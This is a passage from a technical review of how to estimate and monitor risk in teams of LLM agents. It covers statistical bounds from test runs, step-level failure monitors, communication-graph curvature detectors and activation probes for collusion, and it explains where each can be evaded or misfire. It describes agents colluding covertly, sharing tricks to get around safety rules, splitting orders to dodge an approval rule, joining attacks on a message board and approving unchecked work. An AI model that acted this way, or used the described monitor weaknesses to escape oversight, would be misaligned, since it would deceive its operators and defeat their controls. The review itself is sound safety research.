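Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, accept that no test before deployment can settle how risky the agents are. They propose combining several imperfect kinds of evidence: simulations, records of actual use, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming. Their staged approach, which gradually increases exposure to harm, assumes that one organisation controls all the agents.

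For the purchasing agents, the first stage could be a simulation with invented suppliers and money. In a pilot, the agents could search real offers while a person placed every order. Next, they could place orders themselves up to a total of $500 a day, and the operator would raise that limit only after reviewing the results. At each stage, the operator can compare the failures with those it expected from the previous stage. If the agents never split an order in simulation but propose splitting one in the pilot, the simulation missed something, and the operator has reason to trust its other results less.

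The difficult decision is when to move on from a pilot. Reid and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to each organisation, because it depends on the use and the consequences of a failure. An organisation that has chosen a level still needs to know whether its pilot was large enough to show that the agents meet it.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose an operator runs a team of agents 300 times, starting each run afresh, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A team with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once during the test, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. A rate just below 1% is still compatible with the test result and would produce about 1,000 failures in 100,000 runs.

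Once there are a few dozen clean runs, dividing three by their number gives a good approximation of the bound.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

By this measure, many of the simulated results are weak. Huang and colleagues conclude from the secret-number test that strict monitoring and the lack of an agreed code significantly reduce the risk of hidden messages. But they tested one small model ten times, and ten failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 25%. The test also had no unmonitored group for comparison.

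### Extrapolating to rare failures

Few operators can run 300,000 tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by also measuring how close a model came to failing. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time but still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, *p*.

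The method looks at the prompts with the highest values of *p*, because they carry much of the risk. It converts each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare. If Q(*n*) is the score that only one prompt in *n* reaches, statistical theory suggests that for large *n* the scores approximately follow a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* × Q(*n*) + *b*

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. They then calculate Q(*n*) for the number of prompts expected in deployment and convert the result back into a probability.

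Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 succeeds one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds one time in a thousand. On the fitted line, −log *p* halves with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should succeed about 3% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 18%. A test that tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have found no successes.

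Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler statistical model.

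The paper also reports that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes a system look safer than it is.

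These results assume that the test prompts resemble those in deployment and that users do not adapt their requests to earlier answers. Both are hard to maintain in a group of agents, because each agent's input includes what the others have written. For example, a forecast based only on runs that started fresh would have missed the inherited drift in the stock-trading task.

Measuring *p* is also harder for a group. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular text directly from the model, without waiting for the model to write it. This can't be done for a long run with several agents and tools. An operator could instead treat the whole run as one prompt and estimate *p* by repeating it many times from the same starting point. The method might still work, but it was built for single models and would need to be validated for groups.

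### When agents learn from one another

Repeating whole runs helps only if the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chance of failure in another. Suppose the 300 clean runs came in ten batches of 30, and the agents in each batch shared a memory that made all 30 runs succeed or fail together. The operator would then have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 1%.

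Learning can also raise the failure rate after the test has ended. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a way around a safety rule. If the runs are independent, 100,000 of them should produce about 10 failures. But suppose the first agent to discover the trick leaves a note, and every later agent uses it. The discovery takes about 10,000 runs on average, so roughly 90,000 of the 100,000 runs fail. In both cases, a test of 300 runs has a 97% chance of showing no failures.

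In OpenAI's July runs, most of the agents on the message board joined the attack after one of them reported success. For estimating risk, the roughly 1,200 agents on that board were therefore closer to one large trial than to 1,200 separate ones. The July runs were also not fully independent of the earlier ones, because of how the main model had been trained.

Huang and colleagues note that groups that adapt over repeated interactions may settle into a stable pattern, move in cycles, or lock into whatever pattern formed early. Two identical teams can therefore end up with different failure rates. To measure this, an operator would have to run many isolated copies of the whole environment, each for as long as the agents will share a memory in actual use. To show that at most 1% of environments fail, the operator would need 300 copies with no failures.

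It takes less effort to limit how long agents can learn from one another. If the operator in the example clears the shared memory after every 100 runs, a discovery can affect at most the rest of its batch, and the expected number of failures falls from about 90,000 to about 500. An alarm during the run could reduce that number further. Clearing the memory protects much less if the operator also trains the model on those runs, since the model may retain the trick after the memory is cleared.

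## Signals in the agents' messages and actions

Once the agents start work, a monitor that reads their trajectory has to judge the run again after every step. If it wrongly raises an alarm at 5% of harmless steps, and its mistakes at different steps are independent, it will interrupt almost half of all harmless 12-step runs.

### A decision at every step

*AgentForesight* describes a monitor for teams of agents that solve problems together. After each step, the monitor receives the task and the record so far, and outputs either "continue" or "alarm". An alarm stops the run and identifies the step that went wrong, the agent responsible and the reason.

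The target is the decisive error, which is the earliest step where a correction would have made the failed run succeed. In one run, a search agent returned Horwich instead of Bolton at step 3, and that answer was the decisive error. A mistake that another agent later fixes is not decisive, because the run still succeeds.

The paper's formal definition is looser than this. A step qualifies if some correct replacement for it, followed by some possible continuation, leads to success. Suppose a team makes a sound plan at step 1 and an arithmetic slip at step 6. A different, equally sound plan might have avoided the slip by luck, so the formula could select step 1 even though nothing was wrong with it. In practice, the labels came from planted errors and from the judgement of another language model.

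### Building runs with a known error

The researchers collected 2,272 trajectories from teams that ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The typical team had only two agents. In coding tasks, one wrote a program and the other tested it. In maths tasks, one solved the problem and the other checked the answer. In research tasks, a manager sent questions to a search agent. Runs averaged 11.5 turns.

Of these trajectories, 1,158 count as safe, meaning only that the team completed its task without a decisive error. The researchers also removed every run with a tool error and kept only runs in which GPT-5.4 confirmed that each turn served the current goal. Ordinary successful runs are messier, so a monitor may raise more false alarms on them than on this filtered set.

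The other 1,114 runs failed, and by the paper's counts, about two thirds of them contain planted errors. To plant an error, the researchers replaced one turn of a successful run with a faulty one and kept the new version only if its final result was wrong. In one coding run, the testing agent had just received the message that all tests had passed. The replacement turn contained a claim that the program had an unresolved fault, and the agent then reported that the tests had failed.

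The remaining third failed without interference, so GPT-5.4 was used to find the decisive step. It first proposed candidates in five separate passes, then checked in three more whether each candidate step existed, contained a substantial error, caused the failure, and was the earliest step to do so. A candidate became a label only if at least two of the three checks confirmed all four points. Because the same model proposed and checked the candidates, a mistake it makes consistently could have ended up in the labels.

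### Training in two stages

The monitor, AgentForesight-7B, started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. The first stage of training used pairs of records that differed by a single turn. The right response was to continue if the record ended just before the decisive error, and to raise an alarm naming the step and agent responsible if the record included it. Training made the right response more likely relative to wrong responses the model itself had produced.

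The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each record, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. Continuing on a harmless record earned 1 point. Raising an alarm on a harmless record, or missing an error, cost 1 point. A justified alarm earned:

score = *w*₁ × exp(−(named step − true step)² / 2σ²) + *w*₂ × credit for the agent

The two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, add up to 1, and σ sets how quickly the credit falls with distance. If σ were 1, an alarm that was one step off would earn 61% of the credit for the step, and one that was two steps off would earn 14%. The model also lost points for responses in the wrong format.

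### How often it found the error

The test set had 169 safe and 163 failed runs. AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm in 125 of the failed runs, a recall of 77%, and in 4 of the safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. It identified the exact step in 97 of those 125 failed runs and a wrong step, usually a neighbouring one, in the other 28.

The paper's main score, exact-step F1, is a kind of average of the share of failed runs in which the monitor identifies the exact step and the share of alarms that do so. A perfect monitor scores 100.

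| Monitor | Failed runs with exact step named | False-alarm rate | Exact-step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 59.5% | 2.4% | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 43.2% | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 59.8% | 37.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 38.0% | 67.9% | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 85.8% | 27.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 68.6% | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 36.2% | 46.2% | 21.1 |

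AgentForesight-7B's advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms. The two monitors named the exact step almost equally often, but DeepSeek interrupted 73 safe runs and AgentForesight-7B interrupted 4. The other models received instructions but no training on runs like these, so their results are better evidence of the value of matching training data than of what a large model could achieve as a monitor. Used alone, the first training stage raised the F1 from 21.1 to 35.6, and the second raised it from 21.1 to 50.4.

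AgentForesight-7B scored much higher on maths (77.4) and coding (78.9) than on research tasks (48.7), where DeepSeek-V4-Pro came fairly close with 41.8. Planted errors account for about 90% of the failures in maths and coding, but only about a third in the research tasks. The monitor may have learned partly to recognise the kinds of fault that researchers plant. But the tasks differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't prove that natural errors are harder to find.

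A second test used Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from failed runs of other multi-agent systems. AgentForesight-7B identified the step with 57.7% accuracy and the agent with 73.1%. The figures were 38.1% and 66.7% for GPT-4.1, and 37.2% and 65.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Since the benchmark contains no successful runs, it cannot measure false alarms.

AgentForesight-7B's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash on this benchmark may be smaller than it looks. No single number of runs in a benchmark of this size would produce all the published percentages. A likely explanation is that each monitor's accuracy covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. The smallest counts that fit the percentages are 15 correct steps out of 26 for AgentForesight-7B and 16 out of 43 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If this explanation and these counts are right, the two monitors found the exact step about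 equally often, and AgentForesight-7B raised fewer alarms.

### Early for the outcome, not for the error

AgentForesight-7B can stop a run before it fails, but its training discourages it from warning before the error. Both stages of training count an alarm as a mistake if the record ends just before the decisive step. If the decisive error in the purchasing example is the proposal at step 8 to split the order, then by this standard the monitor should let the run continue at steps 6 and 7, despite the purchasing agent's remark about the delivery date. An alarm at step 8 would come seven steps before the harm, but it would be a detection when measured from the onset.

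The published scores don't establish that the alarm would come at step 8 either. They compare the labelled step with the one the monitor identifies, which may be a step it processed earlier. An alarm at step 12 that correctly identified step 8 would get a full score. Such a delay can occur, because in one false alarm the monitor identified step 10 of a maths run based on a message that appeared only at step 11.

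Checks also slow a run if the agents have to wait for them. AgentForesight-7B took about one second per check on a high-end graphics processor, so it would add about 12 seconds to an average run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 26 seconds per check, which would add about five minutes.

### Learning from the final result alone

Labelling the decisive step in every failed run takes a lot of work. The monitor in *PrefixGuard* needs only the final result of each training run as a label. During monitoring, which uses no language model, a program turns each step into a record with fixed fields, such as the action, the tool and the result, and assigns weights to the words in it. A small neural network then sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A second network keeps a running summary of these events and updates the estimated risk after each step.

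The operator chooses a horizon *H*, which sets how far ahead the monitor should look. The training label for a record that ends at step *t* of a run with *T* steps is:

label = 1 if the run fails and *T* − *t* ≤ *H*, otherwise 0

With a horizon of *H* = 3, only the last four records of a failed run count as dangerous, while with an unlimited horizon all of them do. The researchers set the alarm threshold using a separate group of successful runs, choosing a value that the highest score would exceed in about 10% of them.

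The data came from 62,227 runs on four benchmarks for individual agents, covering web browsing, customer service, specialised skills and command-line work. In the table, lead time is the share of the run left at the first alarm, and the average counts missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Recall | False-alarm rate | Lead time to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (browsing) | 3 steps | 51% | 7% | 4% of the run |
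| | Unlimited | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (specialised skills) | 3 steps | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| | Unlimited | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 62% |

With the short horizon, the browsing monitor missed half of the failures and left an average of less than one step to act. With the unlimited horizon, the command-line monitor left more than half of the run to act, or about 23 steps in a run of average length.

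Part of that long lead may come from the monitor recognising the task. Every task in the test also appears in the training data, so the monitor could learn which tasks agents usually fail and raise an alarm in the opening steps. A version that kept no running summary did slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two, which suggests that tracking the course of the run adds little to the text of a single step. According to the paper, nobody has measured the monitor's performance on new tasks or new agents. An operator who runs the same jobs every day could still use such an alarm, but it would reflect how often agents fail that task more than whether this particular run is going wrong.

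Training a monitor on final results creates another problem when the harm lies in how the agents reach those results. The researchers wrote five rules for a shop's customer service, for example that an agent may change an order only while its status allows it. They checked the recorded tool calls against these rules. Of 265 runs that passed the benchmark, 21 broke at least one rule. The purchasing agents in the example would also pass, because the pumps arrive. A monitor trained on such labels would learn to classify the split orders as normal, so an operator who cares about the approval rule has to check it separately.

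*PrefixGuard* and *AgentForesight* solve different problems, and neither paper tests the other's monitor. PrefixGuard warns earlier, but its false-alarm rate is around 10% and it was tested only on individual agents. AgentForesight-7B had fewer false alarms and was tested on teams of agents, but on a small, filtered set of runs.

### Simple rules and wasted work

Fixed rules can detect some failures without a trained model. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 165 research questions to a team with a coordinator, a search agent and an agent that ran programs. The rules issued a warning when the team repeated an action, found little new information, hit a series of tool errors or used up its budget without progress. In one run, the coordinator requested the same search twice and kept reopening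 the same pages about a poem by Audre Lorde, until the system ended the run because of the repetition.

The team produced a usable answer in 98 runs and failed in 67. According to the published counts, the rules issued a warning in 56 of the failed runs (a recall of 84%) and 27 of the usable ones (a false-alarm rate of 28%). Both rates are well above those of the trained monitors. In one of the usable runs, the program-running agent failed three times, but the team had already found good evidence and answered the question.

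In the study's failed runs with a warning, the team used an average of 54.5% of its tokens (words or word fragments) after the first warning on the easiest questions, 63.8% on the middle level and 46.8% on the hardest. Stopping every run at its first warning would have saved about half of the tokens in these failed runs but lost the 27 usable answers. Some of those answers were probably wrong, since only 12 of the 30 usable answers that the researchers sampled were correct.

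Li and colleagues also tried using the warnings to redirect the team. After a loop warning, the coordinator had to vary its search, and after a warning about missing evidence, it had to open a source. In a pilot on 10 questions of medium difficulty, the team gave a usable answer to 8, compared with 62% of questions at this level without the intervention. A team with a 62% success rate would answer at least 8 out of 10 about one time in five by chance. The share of tokens used after the first warning fell from 63.8% to 30.4%, but the 30.4% comes from a single failed run.

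These warnings concern wasted effort, and some come only after a failure has begun. For example, a rule can detect repeated searches only once a team has started repeating them. The rules would also be of little use for predicting the purchasing agents' unapproved payment, because those agents make steady progress toward it.

### Signals that performed badly

Several plausible signals have done poorly in tests, including surprise. A monitor can measure how unlikely each turn is according to a language model and raise an alarm when the text becomes unusual. This can miss errors because an agent can state a false fact, such as the wrong town, as fluently as a true one. In the *AgentForesight* test, the method reached an exact-step F1 of 14.1, while simply asking the same model to look for errors reached 21.1.

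Asking a general model to estimate the risk has also worked poorly. *PrefixGuard* compared its trained monitor with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 200 records, using a measure of precision averaged over different alarm thresholds. A random monitor would score the same as the share of records that are dangerous. On the specialised-skills benchmark, that share was about 9%, DeepSeek scored 8%, and the trained monitor scored 59%. On browsing, DeepSeek scored 45% and the trained monitor 84%. One of the older methods in the comparison caught every failure on three benchmarks, but with at most about 8% of the run left.

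A signal can even point the wrong way. In *I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed*, a post on the programming site DEV Community, JEONSEWON describes trying to recognise a failing multi-agent system early enough to stop it, and reports that the result "came back backwards". One person's informal account is weak evidence about the method, but it helps balance papers that report success.

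Three of AgentForesight-7B's four false alarms came in maths runs where a checking agent reported a wrong result and then corrected itself. This suggests one way a reversal could happen. Careful checking produces messages about errors, so a monitor that counts them could rank a careful team as more dangerous than one that never checks its work.

### The pattern of communication

Agents can also lead one another astray while every message looks harmless, so some researchers study the communication graph, in which each agent is a node and the messages between agents form links. In *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) look for early signs of trouble in the links' Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which measures how closely the contacts of two linked agents overlap.

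They first give each link a weight. The weight rises with the similarity between the sender's current message and the receiver's previous one, and falls if a language model finds the sender's message unlikely. Each agent's weights then become shares that add up to 1. The curvature of the link between agents *i* and *j* is:

κ(*i*, *j*) = 1 − *W*(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ*) / *d*(*i*, *j*)

Here *mᵢ* and *mⱼ* are the two agents' sets of shares, and *d* is the length of the shortest path between the agents. *W* is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of links it crosses.

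Suppose six agents work in two groups. A, B and C all exchange messages with one another, and so do D, E and F. Only the link between C and D connects the groups. Every link runs both ways and has the same weight, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Link | Shares of the first agent | Shares of the second agent | *W* | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | ½ on B, ½ on C | ½ on A, ½ on C | ½ | +0.5 |
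| C–D | ⅓ each on A, B, D | ⅓ each on C, E, F | 5/3 | −0.67 |

For A and B, the half on C already matches, and the other half moves one link, from B to A. For C and D, the plan with the smallest total distance moves a third from A to C (one link), a third from D to E (one link) and a third from B to F (three links), for a total of 5/3.

Positive curvature means that two agents share many contacts, so the same claims may circulate among them and appear to gain support. Negative curvature marks a bottleneck, a single link that carries everything between two groups and can pass an error from one to the other. A link's curvature can change when other links in the graph change. If A and F start exchanging messages, the curvature of C–D rises from −0.67 to 0, even though C and D communicate as before.

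Curvature alone cannot tell a dangerous echo chamber from a productive discussion, since both create tight circles. Luo and colleagues therefore train a model on harmless runs to predict the content of the next messages and the next curvature of every link. The alarm score adds up the errors of both predictions:

score = Σ (error in message content)² + λ × Σ |error in curvature|

The constant λ sets how much the curvature counts. A tight circle should raise no alarm if the content of the discussion explains it.

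### What the simulated attacks can show

Luo and colleagues tested the method on about 2,000 harmless and 2,000 risky runs of simulated teams with 12 to 15 agents. In the attacks, harmful influence spread through messages that at first looked acceptable. Other runs contained no attack, but the agents had limited memory, delayed replies, garbled wording or too many roles. The lead time in the table is measured from the alarm to the first visible violation in the attack runs.

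| Monitor | AUROC, attacks | AUROC, other failures | Lead time to visible violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message content only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 rounds |
| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 rounds |
| Graph network without curvature | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 rounds |
| Content and curvature together | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 rounds |

In a separate timing analysis, curvature began to shift five to six rounds before a visible violation in echo chambers, six to seven rounds before one in chains of false claims, and about four rounds before one when agents departed from their roles.

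This lead is partly due to the design of the attacks. The researchers required that the early messages contain no explicit violation, so a monitor that looks for violations in the text had little to detect. The result shows that curvature can add information when an attack follows this pattern, but not how often real failures begin with a long phase of harmless messages. The content-only monitor also classified messages individually. A language model that reads the whole conversation, as AgentForesight-7B does, might have detected the attack sooner.

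The lead times are also generous because Luo and colleagues ignore every alarm raised before they introduce the risk, in order to exclude alarms that the attack cannot have caused. Under this rule, a monitor that raised an alarm in every round of every run would get the longest possible lead time. Lead times are therefore informative only alongside a false-alarm rate, and the paper gives none for complete harmless runs at the same thresholds. If the onset is when the risk enters the run, all the alarms that count are detections rather than predictions.

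For the failures without an attack, the paper reports a shorter lead time of 3.4 rounds. It defines lead time as the number of rounds before the first visible violation but reports no violations in these runs, so it is unclear which event the 3.4 rounds precede.

The paper does report false alarms for a deliberately difficult case, short stretches of healthy teamwork with high curvature. Curvature alone raised an alarm in 32% of these stretches, and the combined method did so in 7%. A long run can contain many such stretches. If a run had ten and they were independent, the combined method would have about an even chance of raising at least one false alarm.

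In the simulation, removing curvature from the method lowered the AUROC on attacks from 0.88 to 0.75 and roughly halved the lead time. But the simulated attackers did not know about the monitor. An attacker who did could try to keep the usual pattern of contacts, and agents that coordinate without exchanging messages would leave no links to measure.

If every agent on a message board reads every other agent's posts, all the links have high curvature whatever the agents discuss, so curvature can't show when the discussion turns harmful. In the Hugging Face case, 53 agents posted in the first three hours. If they all read each other's posts and the links had equal weight, the curvature would be about 0.98 both while they traded tips and while they planned a break-in. Checking for any links at all would have been simpler and more useful. The agents were supposed to work alone, so the first link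 between them would have justified an alarm.

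## Signals inside the models

Because agents can hide their coordination in innocent-looking text, researchers have also looked for collusion in the models' activations. In the first published results, detection was almost perfect. A later study with better comparison groups found that the detectors mostly detected the instruction to collude, and were much worse at detecting whether the agent followed it.

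### How a probe scores one agent

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, 5,120 of them in the open model Qwen3-32B. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

The *z* values are the activations, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and the *w* values are the weights. For example, three rescaled activations of 1.2, −0.5 and 2.0 with weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8 would give a score of 0.72 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.32.

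The weights come from labelled examples. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from the middle layers at the end of agents' public messages and labelled each agent as colluding or honest. They then used logistic regression, a standard method, to find the weights that best separated the two groups. They call the result a "deception direction", but the method doesn't justify the name because training picks up any difference between the groups, whether or not it has to do with deception.

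### Testing every possible subgroup

A collusion monitor has one score per agent, but the number and identity of any colluding agents are unknown. HELIOS, the statistical framework that Rose and colleagues propose, compares the hypothesis that no agents collude with the hypothesis that some group of two or more does. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 such groups, or 11 for four agents and 1,013 for ten.

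The comparison uses each agent's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its score if it colludes divided by the probability of the same score if it is honest. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for honest agents and on 2 for colluders. The ratio for a score *s* is then e^(2*s* − 2), so a score of 1 is equally likely from an honest agent or a colluder.

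| Agent | Score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 20.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.05 |

If the scores are independent, the ratio for a group is the product of its members' ratios. Agents outside the group don't affect the ratio, because they are honest under both hypotheses.

| Suspected group | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A and B | 55 |
| A, B and C | 20 |
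| A and C | 7.4 |
| A, B and D | 2.7 |
| A and D; B and C; all four | 1.0 each |
| A, C and D | 0.37 |
| B and D | 0.14 |
| B, C and D | 0.05 |
| C and D | 0.02 |

The generalised likelihood-ratio test takes the largest ratio, here 55 for A and B. When the size of the shift in colluders' scores is unknown, it also uses the shift that best fits each group. The operator could instead average the ratios over all 11 groups, which gives 8.0. Because the test picks the most suspicious of 11 groups, and some subgroup of an honest team will often look suspicious by chance, a ratio of 55 does not mean that collusion is 55 times as likely as honesty. The operator therefore has to set the alarm threshold using harmless runs.

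Rose and colleagues derive two simpler statistics from this test. Peak Suspicion is the highest score in the team (2.5 in the example), and it follows from the test if only one colluder's score is raised. Deception Split is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two (2.0 in the example), and it follows if exactly two of four agents collude and their scores rise by the same amount. Both derivations assume that the scores are independent, which is doubtful for agents that read the same discussion.

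If the monitor knew exactly which agents might collude and how far their scores would shift, the likelihood-ratio test would be the best possible. No other test could have a higher recall at the same false-alarm rate. But a test that is best for one group and one shift can be poor for another. Two invented teams show this, using the same bell curve for honest agents:

| Scores of the four agents | Honest teams with an equally high top score | Honest teams with an equally high average |
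|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 44 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 740 |

The highest score in a group easily reveals one agent with a strong signal but misses four agents with weak ones, while the average picks up the weak signals but misses the single strong one. The same applies over time. If an agent colludes rarely but with a strong signal, its highest score is the best evidence, but if it colludes constantly with a weak signal, the sum of its scores is better. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and they think there probably isn't one.

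### Near-perfect scores on NARCBench

To test these methods, Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks for teams of four agents. In half the runs, two of them receive a secret instruction to collude and a private channel for planning. In the other half, all four are honest.

The training runs are committee discussions that end in a vote between two options. Their 50 scenarios come from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. Rose and colleagues kept the 36 of 50 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their assigned option and their messages showed coordination. They then applied the trained probes unchanged to two new environments. The first covers six other kinds of work, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. In the second, one blackjack player secretly passes information about the cards to another.

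The tests used four open-weight models. Anyone who runs these models can record their activations. Each range in the table covers five ways of combining the agents' activations: Peak Suspicion, Deception Split, a measure of how similar the agents' activations are, and two trained classifiers.

| Model | AUROC, committees | AUROC, other work | AUROC, blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
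| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The paper's headline result is that the best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack. But the best method differed between models, and an operator would have to choose one before knowing the results. On GPT-OSS-20B, the similarity measure scored 0.99, while Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than chance.

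The results for other kinds of work were weaker. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method had a recall of 38% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which means no false alarms because there were only 36 harmless runs. When two of eight Qwen3-32B agents colluded, the best AUROC on other work was 0.64, compared with 0.88 for teams of four, while on blackjack it stayed at 1.00.

Rose and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to find the colluding blackjack runs from the conversation alone. Without guidance, it marked all 40 runs as suspicious. With examples from the committee task, which were similar to the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs and raised no false alarms. With examples of blackjack collusion, it classified all 40 runs correctly. The probes therefore had their clearest advantage when the monitor had no examples of the form the collusion would take.

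All of these colluders were following instructions. Rose and colleagues also tested for collusion that nobody had asked for, using another research group's environment in which two agents check each other's work. A software fault limits the length of their messages, so neither agent can send enough for a proper check, but some agents approve the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusion. The best method had an AUROC of 0.73, the similarity measure reached 0.64, and the other three performed at chance. The researchers do not know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly, so the low scores may partly reflect unreliable labels.

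They also simulated a message board where agents could post solutions for others, like the one in the Hugging Face incident. Only four agents did so in 1,152 runs, too few to test a detector.

### Measuring distance from normal behaviour

Another detector, AcMAS, doesn't need examples of colluders to learn a direction. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, average the final-layer activations of agents in harmless runs and measure how far each new agent departs from that average:

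divergence = 1 − cosine similarity(agent's activations, normal average)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. AcMAS raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments. About 50 harmless records are enough to build a stable average, and each check takes a few milliseconds.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on agents that attackers had compromised through planted prompts, manipulated tool results or false entries in memory. AUROC ranged from 0.976 to 0.995, recall from 92% to 95%, and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 7%. None of these tests involved agents that agreed to collude.

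### Agents that refuse to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder received a secret instruction and no honest agent did. A high AUROC could therefore reflect the instruction, the goal it describes, or the agent's decision to pursue it. As precautions, Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the scenarios, gave all four agents the same final request, and showed that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents. But each colluder's input still contained the secret instruction when they recorded the activations. The test on honest agents could not show whether a probe detects secret instructions, because none of those agents had received one.

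Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, designed a benchmark to separate these explanations. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B and added several kinds of agents:

- Refusers receive the colluders' instruction and private invitation word for word, plus a note saying that they have decided not to take part. They then refuse in the private channel.
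- Honest coordinators receive a private briefing and a private channel for a legitimate purpose, such as making sure that the committee examines all the evidence.
- Free choosers receive the instruction to collude and a sentence saying that the decision is theirs.

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe with the NARCBench method, but it could not tell colluders, which followed the instruction to collude, from refusers, which rejected it (AUROC 0.46, about chance). They then rebuilt the AcMAS detector, whose code is not public. Their version also failed to separate the two groups, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, along with 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents.

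Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe, with refusers and honest coordinators among its harmless examples. Its results looked much better: before the vote, it detected 86% of collusion attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate, and it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00.

The two groups still had different prompts, because only the refusers had the refusal note. To see how much this mattered, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, then passed the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Since both groups had originally received the instruction, the perfect score must have come largely from the probe recognising an instruction to collude without a refusal next to it. The 0.61 measures how well the probe could separate the groups using activations from their public messages alone.

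A weakness of this test is that, without the instruction, the probe receives input unlike anything in its training, which could lower the score by itself. The score also fell less when the test was repeated, to 0.746 on a code-review task and to 0.797 and 0.774 with two other models. Before running these repeats, Mohsin and Rahman had decided that a score of 0.75 or below would confirm the finding, so code review just met the threshold and the two models just missed it.

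Another comparison avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. In some runs, the colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for their option. The probe flagged 59% of these runs, 90% of runs in which the colluders acted on the instruction, and 5% of runs with refusers. An operator who relied on the probe would often stop agents that had done nothing wrong.

### Reading the vote and the public discussion

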